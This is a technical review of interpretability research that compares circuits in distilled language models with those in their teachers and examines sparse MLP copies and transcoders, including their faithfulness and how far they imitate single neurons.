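Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the student compresses the teacher's sequence of steps into fewer layers rather than stopping halfway through it. The logit lens also supports this conclusion, since at the same relative depth the student's intermediate predictions were more accurate than the teacher's at every layer except the last. One would expect this of a network with fewer layers left to finish the computation.

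These averages can hide large differences between the networks on a particular task. For example, DistilGPT2 can't do the Mary and John task, even though its late layers have a CKA of 0.79 with GPT-2's. Averaging over a whole story also removes most of the information about what happens at any one token, and the answer in the Mary and John task depends on the last token.

A sparse crosscoder makes a finer comparison by learning one set of features from the activations of two models, so researchers can look for features that belong to only one of them. David Baek and Max Tegmark used this method in 2025 to study distilled reasoning models, which are usually small language models trained on reasoning that a larger model wrote. They found feature directions unique to the distilled models, which Haskins and Adams take as evidence that distillation leads to specialized reasoning mechanisms. A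 unique feature shows that the models' activations differ, but researchers would have to intervene on the feature to learn whether the distilled model's answers depend on it.

### Finding the same circuit in both networks

Haskins and Adams compared GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 component by component. In their main task, the model reads text such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2" and must continue the number series. They mean-ablated each head and MLP layer, replacing its output with its average over prompts with scrambled numbers, and kept the component in the circuit if ablating it reduced the logit difference by at least 20%. With only the circuit intact, GPT-2 lost 19% of its logit difference and DistilGPT2 lost 20%. They then worked out each head's role from its attention pattern and looked for a head with the same role in the other network.

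Three of the four main roles in GPT-2 have a counterpart in DistilGPT2. One head detects the numbers in the series, a second moves information about them to the last token, and a third, the successor head, helps produce the next number. DistilGPT2 lacks the fourth role, which in GPT-2 belongs to a head that attends to earlier mentions of a repeated item. Haskins and Adams trained simple classifiers on this head's activations and found that it mostly records the previous number in the series.

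They checked the other roles in two ways. The first was to patch activations from normal prompts into prompts with scrambled numbers. In both networks, the mover head restored at least six times as much of the logit difference as any other head in its layer. The second was to test whether a simple classifier could read the next number from the residual stream. In GPT-2 the classifier was right 29% of the time at layer 7, 75% at layer 8 and 94% at layer 9, where the successor head is. In DistilGPT2 its accuracy peaked at 78% at layer 4, which contains that network's successor head. (The layer and head numbers here start at 0.)

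The student's successor head is more specialized than the teacher's. When Haskins and Adams converted each head's output into scores for words, the correct next number was among the top five in 87% of cases for GPT-2 and 97% for DistilGPT2. But the number the model had just read was also among the top five in 59% of cases for GPT-2 and only 4% for DistilGPT2.

For MLP layers, Haskins and Adams compared the three directions in which each layer's activations vary most. DistilGPT2's MLP layer 4 resembled both layer 9 and layer 10 of GPT-2, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69, so they concluded that the student had merged the two. GPT-2's MLP layer 8, which slightly favors repeating the last number over giving the next one, had no close counterpart in the student. They suggest that distillation removed it because it was harmful. The measurements don't establish either conclusion, since layers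 with similar directions may still compute different things, and layer 8 may lack a counterpart for some other reason.

### What the network loses without a component

Ablating each of these heads shows how much a network depends on it. The table gives the percentage of its logit difference that each network lost, followed by the loss in logits, calculated from the intact networks' logit differences of 6.11 and 3.75. L9H1 means head 1 in layer 9.

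| Role | GPT-2 head | Loss | DistilGPT2 head | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attending to repeated items | L1H5 | 28% (1.7) | None found | – |
| Detecting numbers | L4H4 | 33% (2.0) | L2H4 | 88% (3.3) |
| Moving numbers to the last token | L7H11 | 42% (2.5) | L3H11 | 73% (2.7) |
| Finding the next number | L9H1 | 35% (2.1) | L4H1 | 78% (2.9) |

Haskins and Adams conclude that the student depends more on individual heads than its teacher does because it has fewer backups. The percentages support this, but they exaggerate the gap between the networks because the intact student has a much smaller logit difference to begin with. Removing the mover head reduces the logit difference by nearly the same number of logits in both networks. The gap is clearest for the number-detecting head. There is also direct evidence that GPT-2 has a backup for this head, since patching L4H10, a second head in the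 same layer, restored some of the performance.

They found the same pattern in two other teacher-student pairs. One was BERT and DistilBERT, and the other was Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron, a 4-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA made from it. In all three pairs, the student has half as many layers as the teacher. If the student spread the same work evenly over half as many components, each would matter twice as much, even if the student had as many backups for its size as the teacher. The table therefore includes a column with the teacher's average loss doubled.

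| Pair | Teacher's average loss per component | Doubled | Student's average loss (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Minitron | 0.8% | 1.7% | 2.2% (1.6–2.9) |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | 3.1% | 6.1% | 12.2% (6.4–18.8) |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.3% | 12.5% | 16.9% (10.7–23.5) |

For the Llama and BERT pairs, the doubled figure lies within the student's interval, so the student's having half as many components could explain most of the difference. Only DistilGPT2 shows clear signs of extra fragility, though the doubled figure is only just outside its interval.

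Ablation can also show that two components with similar activations have different roles. The activations of BERT's last MLP layer and DistilBERT's have a cosine similarity of 0.93, one of the highest between components of the two networks. But ablating the last MLP layer reduces the logit difference on the number task by 77% in BERT and only 5% in DistilBERT.

### The alignment score

Comparing circuits by hand takes too long for large models, so Haskins and Adams propose a score that combines similarity with the results of ablation. First, they ablate every component $c$ and divide the resulting drop in the logit difference by the largest drop that any component in that network causes. This gives the component's influence, $I(c)$, between 0 and 1. (If ablating a component improves performance, they set its influence to 0.) Next, they match each teacher component $c_T$ with the student component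 $c_S$ whose activations are most similar, and call that similarity $S$. The alignment score is the average over all $M$ teacher components:

$$A = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{(c_T,\,c_S)} S(c_T, c_S)\,\big(1 - \lvert I_T(c_T) - I_S(c_S)\rvert\big)$$

A pair contributes most when the two components have similar activations and equal influence. The table gives the scores and each network's average logit difference. With each score, Haskins and Adams report the average of the two networks' values and the gap between them, from which each network's value can be calculated. For example, GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 average 1.31 on the Mary and John task and differ by 3.70, so the value for DistilGPT2, the student, is $1.31 - 3.70/2$, or −0.54.

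| Pair | Task | Alignment score | Teacher's logit difference | Student's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Minitron | Factual questions | 0.98 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Llama and Minitron | Numbers | 0.98 | 4.18 | 4.87 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | Numbers | 0.95 | 6.12 | 3.92 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | Number words | 0.94 | 3.85 | −1.68 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | Mary and John | 0.92 | 3.16 | −0.54 |
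| BERT and DistilBERT | Numbers | 0.89 | 0.72 | −0.17 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | Mary and John | 0.88 | 3.15 | 1.35 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | Number words | 0.84 | −0.08 | −0.73 |

Haskins and Adams argue from these results that similar performance does not reliably indicate similar computation. The table also shows that a student can score high without being able to do the task. DistilGPT2 scores 0.92 on names, although it prefers the wrong name on average, and 0.94 on number words ("four, five, six"), where it prefers the wrong answer by an even wider margin. DistilBERT usually gets the names right but has a lower score.

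One reason is that the score gives every component equal weight, even though most have little to do with the task. GPT-2 has 156 components, made up of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Suppose each has a similarity of 0.95 with its partner in the student. Six of them carry out the task with an influence of 1, but their partners have an influence of 0. The other 150 have no influence in either network. The score is then $150 \times 0.95 / 156$, or 0.91, even though none of the six important components has a partner that contributes to the task.

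Dividing by the largest drop in each network also hides how large the drops are. A student that can barely do the task may still have a component with an influence of 1, even if ablating that component makes a poor result only slightly worse. For attention heads, $S$ compares activations that Haskins and Adams first averaged over all the prompts. A head that copies names has to produce a different output for each name, and averaging removes most of that difference.

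The scores also need a baseline. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which aren't teacher and student and differ in architecture, still score 0.77 on the number task. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 score 0.95 on that task with 384 prompts but 0.87 with 100, a larger change than the difference between any two GPT-2 tasks in the table. Haskins and Adams showed that adding random noise to the student's activations lowers the score, to about 0.2 at the highest noise levels. They also tried eight other ways of matching components and scaling influence, and all of them ranked the three pairs in the same order. These tests show that the score detects damage and is fairly stable, but they don't show that it can detect a student that does the task well by another method.

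Haskins and Adams recommend using the score to choose between students with similar accuracy. That is reasonable if the engineer first checks that each student can do the task. Giving more weight to influential components would bring the score closer to what it is supposed to measure.

### One lost skill and one preserved skill

Faumi and Sumanathilaka examined two circuits that earlier researchers had identified in GPT-2. The first performs the Mary and John task, known as indirect object identification. Some of its 26 heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this information to steer later heads away from "John". These later heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

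GPT-2 chose the right name in 94.8% of 1,000 prompts, compared with 35.2% for DistilGPT2. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so the student is systematically biased toward the wrong one. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it may simply choose the name that appears more often, but they didn't test this. One test would be a prompt in which both names appear twice, such as "Mary and John were cooking, Mary was hungry, and John passed the salt to". A student that only counts names should then lose its bias toward "John".

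They also looked for student heads that had taken over the name movers' role. For each of five name movers, they chose the student head that seemed to match it best. Some of these heads had attention patterns similar to those of the name movers, with correlations of up to 0.78, but none attended more to the right name than to the wrong one. They conclude that the circuit has collapsed.

The second circuit handles prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. GPT-2 was right 94.0% of the time and DistilGPT2 87.3%. The total probability of the valid endings was 0.855 in GPT-2 and 0.750 in DistilGPT2. In GPT-2, the largest contributions to the answer come from layer 9, particularly head L9H1. In DistilGPT2, they come from layer 4, including head L4H1, whose attention pattern has an average correlation of 0.945 with that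 of L9H1.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the student actively moving the teacher's mechanism into a shallower layer. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, since a student head that doesn't move names can reach 0.78 with one of GPT-2's name movers. But L4H1 and L9H1 are also the successor heads in Haskins and Adams's number task, where ablating either one hurt performance a lot. That makes it more likely that the two heads have similar roles, although ablating L4H1 on the year prompts would be a more direct test.

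They propose that a circuit survives if its important steps fit into the student's depth, which would explain the difference between the two tasks. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because DistilBERT also has six layers and usually gets the names right. The comparison isn't exact, since DistilBERT can use context from both directions, but it shows that six layers can be enough for a version of the task. The students' starting weights could also explain much of what both studies found.

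### Heads that the student started with

Hugging Face initialized DistilBERT by copying a few layers from its teacher, BERT, instead of using random weights. The guide that accompanied the code, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT* (2019), explains this step and describes a good starting point as crucial for decent performance. The copying script in Hugging Face's *big update w/ new weights* (2019) takes layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11 from the teacher. That version of the script handles only BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, but Hugging Face used the same method to make DistilGPT2 from GPT-2.

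The head numbers suggest that DistilGPT2 started with the same six layers, so its layers 0 to 5 would have begun as GPT-2's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11. The table lists the pairs of heads that Haskins and Adams matched by role in the number task and the Mary and John task, along with the GPT-2 head that each student head would have started from.

| Role | GPT-2 head | Matching DistilGPT2 head | Student head's starting weights |
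|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting numbers | L4H4 | L2H4 | L4H4 |
| Moving numbers | L7H11 | L3H11 | L7H11 |
| Finding the next number | L9H1 | L4H1 | L9H1 |
| Attending to the previous token | L4H11 | L2H11 | L4H11 |
| Detecting repeated tokens | L0H1 | L0H5 | L0H5 |
| Attending to an earlier occurrence (induction) | L5H5 | L3H10 | L7H10 |
| Moving names | L9H9 | L5H2 | L11H2 |

In the first four rows, the student's head started as a copy of the teacher head it matches. The order of heads within a layer has no meaning, so a student trained from random weights would have a 1 in 12 chance of using the same head number for a given role, and about a 1 in 20,000 chance of doing so in all four rows. The last two rows fit as well. *What Survives Distillation?* lists L7H10 as another of GPT-2's induction heads and L11H2 as another of its name movers.

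DistilGPT2 has no counterpart to head L1H5 or to MLP layer 8, and neither layer 1 nor layer 8 is among the six. The student probably never had these components, and training didn't recreate them. Their absence therefore doesn't necessarily mean that distillation removed them as unimportant or harmful.

Copying also makes high CKA similarity unsurprising. Dividing GPT-2's depth evenly among six student layers gives positions 0, 2.2, 4.4, 6.6, 8.8 and 11, which round to the six copied layers. Comparing layers at the same relative depth therefore pairs each student layer with the layer it came from or an adjacent one. Training may have added to the similarity at the last layer. In abhilashpal's forum thread *Training DistilGPT2* (2020), a reply suggests a training command for GPT-2 that includes a cosine loss as well as soft targets and ordinary next-token training. In Hugging Face's code, that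 loss is lower when the student's last hidden state is closer in direction to the teacher's.

The evidence that the Mary and John circuit collapsed also needs rechecking. Faumi and Sumanathilaka count 19 of its 26 heads as absent from the student because they lie in GPT-2's layers 6 to 11. But if Hugging Face copied the six layers, the student started with 15 of the 26 heads, including three of the five name movers. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also patched seven student heads that have the same layer and head numbers as heads in the teacher's circuit, but only the two in layer 0 would have started as copies of those heads. The student's L2H2, for example, would have started as a copy of the teacher's L4H2, which isn't in the circuit. That would explain why patching it does little.

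The more informative heads to test are the student's L4H6, L4H9 and L5H2, which would have started as name movers. Haskins and Adams found that L5H2 still has roughly the right attention pattern but attends to the correct name much more weakly than its GPT-2 counterpart. This may be because it lacks inputs from two of GPT-2's four S-inhibition heads, which are in layer 8, a layer the student didn't receive. Patching suitable activations into L5H2's input would show whether it can still copy the right name.

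Copying doesn't explain everything, and training evidently reorganized parts of the students. The student's MLP layer 4 would have started as a copy of GPT-2's layer 9 but now resembles layer 10 slightly more, so training may have combined some of what the two layers do. The successor head became more specialized. In the task with years, the student's L1H5 has nearly as strong an effect as GPT-2's L1H5, although it would have started as a copy of L2H5. Of the four components that Haskins and Adams matched between BERT and DistilBERT, only the last MLP layer matches the layer it was copied from, though these matches are less certain because the roles of components in those two networks were less distinct.

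A control student could separate the effect of copying the teacher's layers from that of distillation. It would start with the same six layers of GPT-2 and train on the same text as DistilGPT2, but with only the ordinary next-token loss. *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models* (Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues, 2021) describes something close to this, a six-layer network made from layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11 and trained without a teacher on half of the OpenWebText dataset. It reached a perplexity of 46.9 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, compared with 45.3 for DistilGPT2. Another, made from layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, reached 45.2. Copying and ordinary training can therefore produce a network about as good as DistilGPT2 on this measure. Training took 35 to 38 hours, compared with 768 for DistilGPT2.

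Li and colleagues didn't examine the circuits in these networks. If head L4H1 in the first network also finds the next number and handles the year prompts, DistilGPT2 didn't need distillation to acquire either skill from GPT-2. If the head has lost these roles, GPT-2's outputs probably helped DistilGPT2 keep them. Examining that network would also show whether a six-layer model trained without a teacher becomes as dependent on single heads.

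Testing whether soft targets can create such a head requires two more students, both starting from random weights. One would learn from GPT-2's soft targets. The other would learn from text alone, because a language model may develop a successor head without a teacher. If the head reliably appears only in the first student across several random seeds, the soft targets must have caused it to develop.

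## Replacing one MLP layer with a sparse copy

Distillation usually produces a smaller network, but researchers who want to understand a single MLP layer distill it into a copy several times as wide. The layer's own neurons are hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) describes a neuron in Google's Gemma 3 4B that responds to both "red" and "transparent". The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model spreads each concept over several neurons because it has more concepts to represent than neurons. A wider copy has room for one unit per concept. If training also keeps most units inactive on any given token, people may be able to tell what the layer is doing from the few that are active.

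The best-known way to find such units is a sparse autoencoder, a wide layer trained to reproduce its own input with few active units. An autoencoder shows what a layer's activations contain, but not how the layer computes its output from its input. Some of its units may also represent things the layer never uses. A copy trained to predict the layer's output from its input has to perform the same task as the layer. The blog post *Sparse MLP Distillation* gives this as the reason for training such a copy, and argues that two MLPs with the same input–output behavior probably use the same features.

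### Training and testing the copy

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the layer's input and output at each token.
2. Build a copy with one hidden layer, several times as wide as the original's.
3. Train the copy to predict each output from its input, with a penalty on the activity of its hidden units.
4. Put the copy into the model in place of the layer and measure how much the predictions change.

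The loss in step 3 is

$$L = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \lvert z_i \rvert$$

where $y$ is the layer's output, $\hat{y}$ is the copy's, and $z_i$ is the activation of hidden unit $i$. The second term is called an L1 penalty. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer units active but makes the copy less accurate.

Step 4 is the replacement test. Researchers often report its result as loss recovered, which compares the damage done by the copy with the damage done by removing the layer:

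$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{copy}} - C_{\text{intact}}}{C_{\text{ablated}} - C_{\text{intact}}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's cross-entropy on real text. A comment under *Sparse MLP Distillation* gives figures for a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The intact model had a loss of 1.13. Zero-ablating its first MLP layer raised the loss to 3.72, and replacing that layer with a sparse copy raised it only to 1.24. The copy therefore recovered $1 - 0.11/2.59$, or 96%, of the loss. The results for all four layers, numbered from 0, were as follows:

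| Layer | Loss without it | Loss with the copy | Increase over 1.13 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.72 | 1.24 | 0.11 | 96% |
| 1 | 1.84 | 1.18 | 0.05 | 93% |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.21 | 0.08 | 81% |
| 3 | 2.07 | 1.26 | 0.13 | 86% |

The copy of layer 0 has the best score, although it increases the loss twice as much as the copy of layer 1. It scores well because the model can hardly work without layer 0. A percentage is therefore a poor way to compare copies of different layers, and researchers should report the increase in loss with it. Mean ablation usually does less damage than zero ablation, so the same copy usually gets a lower score when mean ablation is the baseline. The percentage and the increase in loss both average over ordinary text, so a copy can do well on both and still fail completely at some rare task.

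### A copy that reproduced the original neurons

The experiment in *Sparse MLP Distillation* used the second MLP layer of a two-layer TinyStories model and a copy four times as wide. Many of the copy's units imitated single neurons. Of all its units, 29% had a decoder vector (the direction in which a unit writes to the residual stream) almost the same as that of an original neuron. With four times as many units in the copy, that is roughly one imitator for each original neuron.

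The imitators were active much more often than the other units and accounted for most of the copy's performance. They were no easier to interpret than the neurons they imitated. The post's author looked at the text that most activated the first 50 units and rated how clearly each unit stood for one thing, on a scale from 0 to 4. The imitators averaged 1.15, the other units 2.83, and units from a sparse autoencoder of the same width 3.18.

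The autoencoder was also more accurate, with a reconstruction error of 1.08, compared with 3.30 for the copy even with the weakest penalty. An autoencoder has an easier task, because it receives the activations it must reproduce, while the copy has to compute them. A stronger penalty didn't help the copy much. At first it shifted some of the computation to the readable units, but then many units stopped activating and the error rose. The post concludes that distillation is worse than an autoencoder for finding interpretable features.

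The commenter who trained the four-layer copies disagreed and recommended a stronger penalty. With a penalty about 16 times as strong as the post's, the imitators almost disappeared, and nearly all the units that still activated were interpretable. These are the copies that recovered 81–96% of the loss. The two experiments used different models and different measures of success. The post's main measure was the error in the layer's output, while the comment's was based on the whole model's predictions, which can change little even when one layer has quite large errors.

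### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained the same kind of copy on larger models and showed how to trace circuits through it. They call it a transcoder. For an input $x$ to the MLP layer, it computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each hidden unit is called a feature. Its row in $W_{\text{enc}}$, the encoder vector, determines what activates it, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder vector, determines what it adds to the residual stream.

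Suppose feature $i$ in an early layer has decoder vector $d_i$, and feature $j$ in a later layer has encoder vector $e_j$. The early feature's direct contribution to the later one, at the same token, is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the text. The product $d_i \cdot e_j$ is fixed once the transcoders have been trained, so it describes the connection between the two features on every input. If the product is 0.5 and the early feature has an activation of 4, the early feature adds 2 to the later one's input. If the product is zero, the early feature can't affect the later one directly. Autoencoder features before and after an MLP layer have no such fixed connection, because the path between them runs through the layer's original neurons, and how strongly those neurons respond changes with every input.

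Transcoders did at least as well as autoencoders in Dunefsky and colleagues' tests, which used GPT-2 small and two Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. For a given number of active features, inserting a transcoder into the model raised the loss no more than inserting an autoencoder did, and often less. The researchers tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, so better-tuned autoencoders might have closed the gap. They also tried to interpret 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

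*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) later reported more favorable results for a modified design, the "skip" transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output. It found that skip transcoders offer a better trade-off than autoencoders between keeping features readable and preserving the model's predictions.

### Reading a circuit

In one test of the method, Dunefsky and colleagues chose a random feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small and tried to work out what it responds to without seeing any text that activates it. They knew only the position of a token that strongly activated it, and traced its inputs backward from there.

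At the same token, the feature received input from two features in the first layer. To find out what these two respond to, the researchers multiplied their encoder vectors by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and semicolons scored highest. Attention heads also brought in information from three features at earlier tokens: one for years one token back, one for surnames two tokens back, and one for an opening bracket six tokens back. Before looking at the text, the researchers guessed that the feature they were studying responds to semicolons between references in an academic citation, and the text showed that they were right.

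They also applied transcoders to the year prompts ("The war lasted from 1737 to 17"). The important features in layer 10 respond to years in a certain range and raise the logits of the years that follow. These features receive information about the starting year through L9H1, the successor head from the number task.

The researchers kept only the transcoder features or layer 10 neurons whose activations varied most across the prompts, and set the rest to zero. A few features did as well as many more neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because it raised the logits of all the two-digit endings about equally. Even the complete transcoder didn't do as well as the original layer on this task.

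A circuit read from transcoders is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers can test it by intervening on that model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because the next word will be "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were already active before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely in cases where the model had chosen correctly. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often wrongly chose "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" more likely, whereas multiplying random features didn't help. These results are good evidence that later layers use these features' directions, but weaker evidence that the MLP layer computes each one as a separate unit.

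Both methods take the attention patterns as given, so they can show what information a head moves but not why it attends where it does. This is one reason researchers have also looked for substitutes for attention heads.

### Features that span several layers

*Sparse MLP Distillation* raises another problem. Just as a feature can be spread over many neurons in one layer, it can be spread over several consecutive layers, and a copy of one layer would then capture only part of it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, address this with cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. The reconstruction of layer $\ell$'s output is therefore a sum over all the layers up to it:

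$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\,\ell'}$$

The researchers replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose layers are trained together. The transcoder had 10 million features, about 88 of them active on each token. With this replacement, the model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was demanding because it used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, and because errors in one layer affect all later layers.

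To study a single prompt, the researchers add the missing part of each layer's output as an unexplained error. The outputs then match exactly, but some of the influence on the answer comes from these errors. On average, this share was smaller with cross-layer transcoders than with ordinary ones. In one example, the researchers could trace 61% of the influence back to the words of the prompt with cross-layer transcoders, compared with 37% with ordinary transcoders of the same total size. In another example, the paths were shorter, averaging 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1.

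A shorter explanation of a model's output may not describe how the model computes it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) shows this with a two-layer network written by hand. The network takes four binary inputs and determines whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. The first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and the second combines the results. Ordinary transcoders recovered both steps. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table of eight features in the first layer, which supplied the final answer directly. The original network, however, stops giving the right answer if the connection between its two layers is cut.

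The sparsity penalty encourages this. It depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's decoder vectors, so the penalty is about twice as large when a feature writes to four layers with equal strength as when it writes to one. Using four separate features would make it four times as large. Once a feature is active in an early layer, having it write to later layers adds less to the penalty than activating the features that would represent the intermediate steps.

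Lange and colleagues found signs of the same effect in language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while similarly trained ordinary transcoders had fairly even counts across layers. They also studied how Gemma 2 2B recalls the word "sell" in the MIT software license. Ordinary transcoders contained features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were also active on other texts. Suppressing these features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to them, and its circuit looked like pure memorization. Nobody knows the true circuit, so the ordinary transcoders could be wrong, but the response to suppression suggests that the model uses something like a verb-form feature.

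### The right output for the wrong reason

Even an ordinary transcoder can reproduce a layer's output by computing it differently from the layer. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) used a layer that returns the absolute value of each number in its input. Two units per number are enough for this, since $\lvert x \rvert = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, and transcoders normally learn exactly those units. Olah then repeated one input vector in the training data, which had 1 in the first three positions and 0 in all the others. When copies of this vector made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature just for it.

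For example, a feature could compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which is 1 for the repeated input, and add the result to the first three outputs. The sparsity penalty favors this solution because it gives the correct answer with one active feature instead of three. But the original layer contains no such unit, so the transcoder has memorized the repeated input when the layer had not.

The difference becomes visible when the input changes slightly. If $x_1$ rises by 0.1, the original layer's first output rises by 0.1 and the others stay the same. With the memorizing feature, all three outputs rise by 0.1. The matrix of these derivatives, which gives the effect of every input on every output, is called the Jacobian. For the first three positions, the two Jacobians are

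$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{copy}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If each matrix is treated as a list of nine numbers, the cosine between them is $3/(\sqrt{3} \times 3)$, or 0.58, even though the two outputs are identical at this point.

Olah then added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, and the memorizing feature disappeared. Wu and colleagues used a similar penalty to make entire student networks rely on the same cues as their teachers. Olah doesn't recommend forcing a perfect match in real models, because superposition should make a layer's Jacobian noisy. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other purposes, a small change to the input will also affect those other purposes.

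### Transcoder features that match single neurons

The memorizing feature comes from an artificial example, but Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of real transcoders with those of the layers they copy. They also looked again at the imitation of neurons, using 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

Unlike a neuron in GPT-2, each neuron in these models computes two numbers from the input, passes the first (the gate) through a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by the second. The gate is normally positive when the neuron is strongly active, but the second number can have either sign. The neuron therefore writes in one direction for some inputs and in the opposite direction for others, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count it as two units. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both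 have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one unit.

At a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6, neuron features were a minority of all features but accounted for much of the activity. The table shows examples.

| Transcoder | Share of features | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
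| Qwen3 4B | 8.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,000 features | 16.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer | 13.0% | 38.0% |

The share depends on the threshold and the layers. With a threshold of 0.7, the average share over the second half of each model's layers ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded 50% in seven of the 13 transcoders. It was usually lower in the first half, where layers may rely more on superposition. The imitators in the TinyStories copy evidently didn't appear only because the model was tiny or the penalty was weak. Most of them wouldn't meet this stricter definition, though, because their encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with those of the neurons.

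Neuron features also account for nearly all of the agreement between the Jacobians. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the layer's. Neuron features alone gave the same figure, and all the other features together gave about 0.05. If these other features captured real parts of the computation, their sum should match the layer's Jacobian better than that, even though a single feature spread over many neurons might match it poorly. In late layers, keeping only the most active neurons, in the same number as the transcoder's active features, matched the Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did.

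The other features also tended to change when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the transcoder again. They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and counted the features in one that had a close match in the other. With 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 recurred, which is about the 20,480 you get by counting each of the layer's 10,240 neurons twice. Many features that weren't neuron features also stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48.

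This result depends on the type of transcoder, however. It came from transcoders that used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained some with JumpReLU, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. In one with 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurring features matched no single neuron. These features are the strongest reason not to dismiss everything except neuron features as an accident of training, but the researchers don't explain what they are.

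Their results on addition in Llama 3.1 8B are also ambiguous. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues had traced this skill to 28 neurons in layer 18, and removing those neurons lowers accuracy from about 94% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream, and removing them lowers accuracy to 31%. Of these features, 63 closely match the neurons and 24 don't. Removing only the 63 lowered accuracy to 75%, while removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect, so they regard the 24 as artifacts. But if the 24 did nothing, removing all 87 should also lower accuracy to about 75%, not 31%. The two groups may compensate for each other's removal, as attention heads do in the Mary and John task.

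### Reconstruction error against KL

A copy can be judged by how closely it reproduces the layer's output or by how little it changes the model's predictions. These two measures can rank copies differently. Suppose the layer's output is (3, 1) at some token, and later layers use the first number but ignore the second. A copy that outputs (3, 0) has a squared error of 1 but leaves the predictions unchanged. A copy that outputs (2.5, 1) has a squared error of 0.25 but changes the predictions.

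Ameisen and colleagues set all but the most active neurons to zero and found that the remaining neurons had a higher reconstruction error than transcoders, and a higher KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the modified model's. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result on Gemma 3 4B, then added a small correction by applying a trained matrix to the remaining neurons' output. This brought the KL divergence below that of transcoders, both in Gemma and in other models, but the reconstruction error was still higher. Adding a linear path from the layer's input and extra vectors for each neuron reduced this error further but didn't improve the KL divergence. Some of what transcoders reproduce therefore seems to make little difference to the model's predictions.

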